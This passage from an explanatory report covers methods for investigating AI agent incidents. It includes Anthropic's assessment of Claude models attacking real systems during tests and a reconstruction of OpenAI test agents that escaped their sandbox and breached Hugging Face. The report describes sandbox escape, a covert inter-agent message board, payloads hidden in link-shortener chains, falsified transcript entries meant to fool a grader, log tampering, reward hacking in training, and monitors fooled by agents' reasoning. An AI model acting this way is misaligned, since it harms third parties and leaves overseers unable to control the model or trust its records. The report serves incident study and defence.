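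Hosted models add variation that the customer can't control. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to a model run by another company, and none of the four comparisons reproduced the original answer. On a system they controlled, all 34 calls matched. The hosted sample is tiny, and the provider may have ignored the seed. But a model's output can change even at settings that should remove randomness, because of small numerical differences between machines or changes in how the provider groups requests.

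A changed model version is a more serious problem because more runs don't help. If the developer has retired the model from day 2, the shop can measure only how its successor responds to N-88. A successor that ignores the note might just be more resistant than the original model.

Outside data may also have changed. The order system might now show order 8114 as refunded, which could lead the agent to refuse a second refund whether or not the note is present. The shop can supply the saved results instead, but if the agent takes a new step in the replay, no saved result exists for it. Someone then has to invent a plausible result, which may affect what the agent does next.

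Replaying an incident without a suspected input is inconclusive if the unchanged replays don't reproduce the incident. Yun and colleagues, whose main study tested whether models could support their findings from incomplete logs, also tried this removal test on the one eligible case they had. The harmful action occurred in neither of the two unchanged runs and in neither of the two runs without the suspected input, so the result doesn't show that the input was harmless.

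Two runs were far too few. Even if the unchanged task caused harm half the time, there would be a 25% chance that neither run showed it. If it caused harm 20% of the time, investigators would need 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They should confirm that the unchanged task reproduces the incident before they interpret the result of removing something from it.

### Automated fault attribution

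Replaying every step of a long task takes a lot of compute, so researchers have asked models to read a failed run and identify the step that caused the failure. Many use Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents. Each run is labelled with the decisive step and the agent responsible. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which the model names the labelled step. Agent accuracy only requires the model to name the right agent, so it is usually higher.

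In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked several recent models directly what caused a failure. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) instead gave models a reorganised record. Their method works backwards from the final result through handovers between agents and repeated details, such as numbers. It then shows the model the linked steps in detail and the rest in outline.

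| Method | Runs tested | Correct step | Correct agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | Who&When, shorter runs | 52% | 65% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | Who&When, longer runs | 36% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly | Who&When, shorter runs | 51% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly | Who&When, longer runs | 36% | 82% |
| CoLFA with GLM-5.3-Flash | Who&When, all runs | 47% | 66% |
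| CoLFA with GLM-5.3-Flash | LongRCA, averaging 156 steps | 24% | 52% |

Even the best of these methods identifies the wrong step about half the time, and they do worse on long runs. On LongRCA, CoLFA came within five steps of the right one in only 36% of runs, though it did better than the eight other methods Luo and colleagues tested and used far less text. The scores for longer Who&When runs are probably imprecise because they appear to come from only 28 runs, so one run changes a score by 3.6 points.

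Some of the difficulty may lie in getting a model to report what it has detected. Zheng, Wu and colleagues trained probes on the internal activity of small open models. With the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, a probe found the right step in 48% of shorter runs, compared with 14% for the best prompt. A company that rents its model usually can't inspect it this way.

Researchers also disagree about which step counts as the failure. Who&When labels the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. At the shop, this is probably when the agent saved note N-88 on day 1. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines the failure step as the earliest one after which every possible continuation fails. That would be the first bad refund call on day 2, because until then the agent could still have ignored the note.

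*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that correcting any one of several steps may be enough to prevent a failure. If investigators name only one step, the shop can therefore miss others it could fix.

These tools are most useful for choosing which steps to replay first. Their answers are still judgements based on reading a transcript, and the benchmarks mostly cover failed tasks rather than attacks. At the shop, such a tool would need the traces from both days.

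### Anthropic's assessment of four incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' task was to find a secret on a target machine. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Anthropic wanted to determine whether the models had made an honest mistake or behaved in a misaligned way.

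Anthropic first leaned towards explaining three of the incidents as mistakes. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, it considered them closer to operational failures because the models' reasoning regularly described the internet as a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew this diagnosis and said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote.

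The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's tool calls, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly identified the system as real in its reasoning for only 1% of its actions. It could recognise the evidence in isolation, but not in the context it had built up.

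Anthropic also edited the transcripts and let the models continue from selected points:

| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added evidence that the target was real | At one point, statements that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often |
| Mythos 5 | Added a plain statement that the host was on the public internet | Uploads by the original route fell to 0% |
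| Mythos 5 | Added a reminder of which systems were in scope | It stopped in 90% of runs if the reminder came last, and 40% if it came three turns earlier |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a registration record for a real business | Action against the target barely changed, from 69% to 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a banner prohibiting access | Action against the target fell from 69% to 23% |

If a mistaken belief fully explained Mythos 5's behaviour, strong evidence that the target was real should have made it stop more often. Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed, without checking, that the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly to complete their tasks. It found no sign that they had pursued other goals or tried to hide what they did.

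A single transcript can make a model's judgement look more reliable than it is. A third model, used for internal research, stopped its attack after recognising a real company's name. When Anthropic reran it from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs, and it never stopped when the company's name was fictitious.

These experiments are good evidence of what changed the models' behaviour, but weaker evidence of what the models believed. The models' written reasoning can be incomplete, and their answers to follow-up questions depended on the wording. For example, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers normally and 27% when told its answer was private. Anthropic's tools for translating internal activity into words can produce made-up explanations, and Anthropic considers their results inconclusive.

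The reruns have their own weaknesses. They kept the earlier part of each transcript, so a model may have continued attacking partly because it had already started. In longer reruns, another Claude model simulated the tools' responses. Language models also graded most of the results, and Anthropic could not check them all by hand. Anthropic examined the fourth incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6, in less depth.

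Anthropic was also investigating its own products. It published the full Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. This makes its conclusions easier to challenge, though outsiders can't repeat the tests that require access to the models' internal activity.

The assessment did not find a single root cause in training. The best lead came from comparing two versions of Mythos 5 that shared their early training. The version with more training on respecting boundaries averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, while the released version averaged 4.1. Anthropic thinks that leaving out some of this training probably contributed to the model's behaviour. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, the omitted training was a system factor, the open internet connection was a contextual factor, and the misread evidence was a cognitive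 error.

An agent's reasoning can also mislead an automated investigator. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself a language model, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when Anthropic removed it. An investigator who uses a model to review an incident should therefore first have it judge the actions without the agent's reasoning.

The shop could use some of these methods. It can question its agent at the point where the agent saved N-88, or edit the context and rerun the task. But it can't inspect a rented model's internal activity or compare versions with different training. The shop would need the developer's help to find out why the model tended to accept a customer's claim.

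## A documented investigation: the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were in an internal OpenAI security test with reduced safeguards, not in a customer product. While trying to pass the test, they left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's production systems. Four groups later reconstructed the events, each from a different set of records.

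In the test, ExploitGym, agents try to break into practice targets using one specified software flaw. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities, so it ran the test without the classifiers, system prompts and automated reviewer that it uses in its products. Most of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can also use, but with more safeguards.

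OpenAI had intended to keep the agents apart. Many had impossible tasks, and while looking for a way to cheat, they discovered they could leave one another messages on a package server, the internal service from which they installed software. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

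### Hugging Face's logs

Hugging Face worked out what the attackers had done before it identified them. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, attributes the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents but says the model behind it was unknown. The company had detected the break-in with the help of a language model that sorts through its security signals. The correlation between several signals raised the alarm.

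To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face joined sandbox logs to the logs of its own platform. It recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into 6,280 clusters. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a company blog's summary of the technical report that Hugging Face released on 27 July, breaks them down by day:

| Day | Actions recovered | Main activity |
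|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the sandbox and setting up remote control |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Gathering information |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through internal systems |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, keeping access and cleaning up |

The log contained too many actions for people to read quickly, so Hugging Face gave it to AI agents. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials that the attackers had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this analysis took hours instead of days.

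Hugging Face first tried hosted models from commercial developers, but their safety filters blocked the material because a real attack command looks the same whether an attacker or an investigator submits it. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. Meghnagi and colleagues warn about this filtering problem and advise companies to have such a model ready.

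The logs were good evidence of what happened on Hugging Face's systems but not of who was responsible. Hugging Face suggested that the attacker had used either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. It did not mention that a developer might have lost control of its own test.

### How OpenAI linked the two cases

On 17 July, the day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI had not yet connected the attack with its own agents.

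Two days later, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual activity by accounts associated with the package server. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the test runs at 17:37. The alert concerned agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI says played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI discovered the intrusion while investigating something else.

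The agents had also stored files in an account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from that account, and they contacted Hugging Face again. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference.

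Three details linked the cases:

- Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response.
- The hostname of OpenAI's package server appeared in Hugging Face's evidence.
- The same Organization 1 account appeared in both investigations.

The credentials alone showed only that a link was possible, since two unrelated thieves can have the same password. The hostname was much stronger evidence because it pointed to a server that OpenAI ran. OpenAI made the connection nine days after its agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's systems, and announced it on 21 July.

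### Earlier signs

OpenAI had noticed parts of the problem three times before the intrusion.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI's report mentions no action |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged probing of the internal network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym and a message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
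| 5 July | After the package server failed, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI took the server offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |

The tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

The alert on 27 June is the most telling. The monitoring worked, and the responders correctly identified both the test and the message board. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board, or how much the agents' communication mattered, during the repairs of 5 and 6 July. OpenAI repaired the server and restarted the agents that had attacked it.

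### The outside investigation

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. OpenAI did not pay them but gave them free use of its models. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and a copy of 1.2 million entries from the message board.

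The board held far fewer messages than entries because the agents split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces and posted each piece separately. After joining the pieces, Wijk and colleagues counted about 6,000 files and 63,000 ordinary messages. Messages were often unintelligible on their own, so the researchers matched them to the transcripts of the agents that had written or read them.

### Rebuilding the missing times

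The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not recover them all with the time and computing power available. Without these timestamps, nobody could tell which agent had discovered something and which had copied it.

Wijk and colleagues looked for moments when an agent happened to learn the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date or by receiving a freshly dated reply from a website. They then spread the steps between two such moments evenly. If an agent saw the time t₀ and, n steps later, the time t₁, the estimated time of the kth step after t₀ is

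t = t₀ + (k/n)(t₁ − t₀)

Suppose an agent saw 14:00 and then, 20 steps later, 14:10. The method would put the fifth step at 14:02:30. The estimate is wrong if some steps took much longer than others, so the method works best when the known times are close together.

To test the method, the researchers hid one known time and estimated it from its neighbours, repeating this about 139,000 times. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covered easy cases. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions. The times the researchers had read directly from transcripts matched these to within seconds, and the estimated times matched to within a few minutes.

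These errors hardly matter for a sequence of events that lasted days, but matter more for deciding who did something first. For example, one agent appeared to have falsified part of its transcript before the message board existed, but Wijk and colleagues think a wrong time or a misordered transcript is a more likely explanation.

### Estimating what was missing

An investigator who receives a selection of records needs to know how much the selection leaves out. On their first two visits, the researchers had at most 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers picked 100 random messages from the board and tried to identify the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and they identified the agent for only three of those.

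OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six of the 15. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, traced 25% of them, and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. Afterward, it invited the researchers back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time, OpenAI had selected every ExploitGym run from the period that mentioned the board's location.

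The researchers then traced another 100 random messages:

- For 93, they found the exact action that had posted the message.
- For six, they identified the agent but not the action. In most of these cases, the transcript had broken off early or a restart of the agent's container had erased part of it.
- For one, they found no author.

They concluded that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of it. Because the second figure is based on a sample of 100, it could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 97%. This range is consistent with a separate estimate that restarts had erased 3% to 4% of the agents' activity.

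The method measures only what agents posted on the board, but they also communicated in other parts of the package server and on outside services. OpenAI estimates that the board carried at least 95% of the unapproved communication on the server, and the researchers' searches suggested that little of the relevant communication was elsewhere.

The copy of the board may not be perfect either. OpenAI made it on 20 July, a day after agents regained administrator access to the server. The researchers saw agents try to edit or delete messages but found no successful attempt, though they had no transcripts from 19 July.

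### False entries in the transcripts

At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained tool calls that the agents had falsified. The agents wrongly thought that an automated grader would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved the task as intended. At least 20% of them showed an interest in tampering with the record, and some found ways to make a transcript show a false command or result.

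All the falsified entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. In one, the transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL", followed by the output "SPOOFTEST". The agents did not try to disguise their reasoning, so they often described what they were doing. The steps they took to prepare a false entry also stayed in the transcript. The message board provided a further check because agents announced their methods there.

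The 7% figure is probably too low. The researchers' first search for deception missed all of these entries, and they found them only by following up on that search's results. A later search specifically for such entries still missed some, including one by the agent that had started the board.

The investigators looked for larger or subtler falsification and found none, though they could not have detected a perfect forgery. They argue that this is unlikely because the agents would probably have produced some half-successful forgeries first, and the transcripts contained only simple tests. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the agents' methods improved gradually.

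The agents also edited log files they could reach inside their containers. This did not affect the researchers' transcripts, which OpenAI's systems recorded by another mechanism.

### How reliable the AI analysts were

Most of the transcripts were too long for a person to read, and many ran to millions of tokens. Wijk and colleagues gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which used about $400,000 in API credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI's filters against dangerous cyber work initially interfered with the analysis, as they had for Hugging Face, but this time OpenAI could switch them off.

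The analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and did not always highlight the most important findings. The researchers caught several errors:

- One analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time.
- Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.
- A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real.
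- A classifier could not reliably distinguish attempts to alter transcripts from attempts to trick the grader, so the researchers merged the two categories.

The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst, which the researchers asked to review the case, suggested that the first had made it sound too serious, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

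GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch their analysts lying, but are not confident they would have noticed.

The researchers think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but no person could have covered this much material in six days. Some of their results therefore deserve more trust than others. They could test the reconstructed times against known times, and the coverage estimate against messages whose authors they could identify. They had no such test for the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people, which rests largely on the analysts' reading.

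### The public links

In September, a fourth group found evidence that had been public since the attack. *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, by Swarm traces, began when three people at the start-up Parse learned that OpenAI agents had tried to use their product in June. While looking for traces of those attempts, they found a dozen links on a public link-shortening service. Each link led to a fragment of encoded text and the identifier of the next link, and together the fragments formed a program aimed at Hugging Face's network.

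The group collected links from the period of the attack, scanned millions of addresses, and wrote software to follow the chains. In two weeks, they decoded more than 80,000 payloads, the pieces of code and data that the agents had hidden in the links. The agents had used hundreds of encoding formats and had also encrypted some payloads with keys that appeared only in other chains.

Hugging Face confirmed that the payloads duplicated ones it already had from its own investigation, so the discovery added little to its understanding of the attack. It had known that the agents used link shorteners but not about this list of addresses, which had stayed online for more than two months. The links contained Hugging Face credentials, which the company had revoked in July. The group published the payloads with credentials and personal data removed, which gave outsiders a way to check the companies'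 accounts.

### How the four accounts compare

| Record | What it could show | What it missed | Where another record agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's logs | What the attackers did on its systems and which credentials they took | Who ran the agents, and why | Activity peaked on 11 July, as it did on the message board |
| OpenAI's alerts, server logs and preserved files | Where the activity came from, and the earlier signs | The link to Hugging Face, until 20 July | Credentials, a hostname and a storage account matched Hugging Face's evidence |
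| Transcripts and message board (Wijk and colleagues) | What the agents wrote about their aims, and how they cooperated | A little under 10% of activity on the board, some communication elsewhere, and events after 13 July | Agents lost access on 13 July, when Hugging Face says it cut them off |
| Public links (Swarm traces) | Code that the agents tried to run | Whether each piece of code worked | Hugging Face confirmed that the payloads matched its own |

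The best evidence that the account is right is that Hugging Face's logs agree with OpenAI's records, which the two companies collected separately on different machines. The agreement between OpenAI and Wijk and colleagues is weaker evidence, because Wijk and colleagues worked from data that OpenAI supplied, and OpenAI's report drew partly on their findings. They did not, however, see that report before publication.

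The accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes agents trying to find or steal the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked, since many already believed their tasks were impossible. The second explanation is better supported because it draws on the agents' messages to one another as well as their private reasoning. Some agents may still have been looking for answers.

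The accounts also appear to conflict about tampering. OpenAI says none of the tampering attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors use, but Wijk and colleagues found false outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Either the graders and monitors use a different log, or OpenAI had not observed the cases that Wijk and colleagues found.

### Criticism and OpenAI's response

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. In *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, Sabin (2026) wrote for Axios that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. In *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, Washenko (2026) welcomed the transparency but added that "real trust in its people would be better".

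OpenAI largely accepts the first criticism. It acknowledges in its report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents. It does not explain why on-call staff decided on 27 June that the test could continue, the decision that most needs explaining.

The outside researchers could not answer this either. They and OpenAI had agreed to limit their investigation to seven questions, mostly about the agents' behaviour, and to leave out OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the researchers' report. The researchers say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They also acknowledge that wanting companies to keep inviting outsiders affected some of their decisions about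 editing and redaction. OpenAI separately hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings.

After the incident, OpenAI used AI to review the reasoning and actions in millions of past runs. It found that, during training that contributed to the research model, agents had increasingly cheated on tasks, probed off-limits systems, and shared data with other agents without permission. Training had sometimes rewarded this behaviour. For example, one agent that had to recreate a program without seeing it found a way to reach the original, copied it, and received a positive score.

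The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board. This is good evidence that impossible tasks and long runs pushed agents towards the board, but OpenAI did not run the same test without the impossible tasks to see whether the attack would still have happened.

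OpenAI argues that its product safeguards would have helped. In preliminary tests, using the instructions and harness from its coding product cut the models' tendency to compromise outside systems to less than 1% of its earlier level. The auto-review test described earlier also supports this claim. These results suggest that a customer's agent would be much less likely to behave this way, but OpenAI designed the tests after it knew what to look for.

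### What would have shortened the work

A clear rule for stopping tests would have helped most. On 27 June, two weeks before the first commands ran on Hugging Face's systems, responders had a confirmed case of agents using a server to communicate and move around the network. A rule to pause any such test until someone senior had reviewed it might have prevented the intrusion.

OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It also says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. An earlier alert would have helped only if the people who received it had stopped the test, so the new rule matters more than the extra monitoring.

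Sharing evidence sooner could also have saved time. OpenAI and Hugging Face were already in contact on 17 July. If Hugging Face had found the hostname of OpenAI's package server by then, and the companies had compared such details, they could have made the link three days earlier.

Better records would have saved the outside researchers much of their effort. If every action had been timestamped, they would not have had to reconstruct the times. If each agent had used its own credential and the package server had logged that credential with every entry, they could have identified the author of each message with a simple search. The invented shop's traces record the time and the agent for every step, which is one reason its investigators could trace the money without an AI analyst.

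The false entries need the same check as the shop's refunds, which is to compare the agent's records with a log kept by the system that receives each call. An ordinary program could have made this comparison, without a model to look for signs of forgery.

A company can recover from an attack before fully reconstructing it. On the page for SANS's *SEC536*, a course on testing AI systems, someone who helped write a Cloud Security Alliance post-mortem of the incident argues that rebuilding from clean copies is better than reconstructing an attack path that may be partly hallucinated. Hugging Face rebuilt its compromised machines, though a company that does this should copy their contents first.
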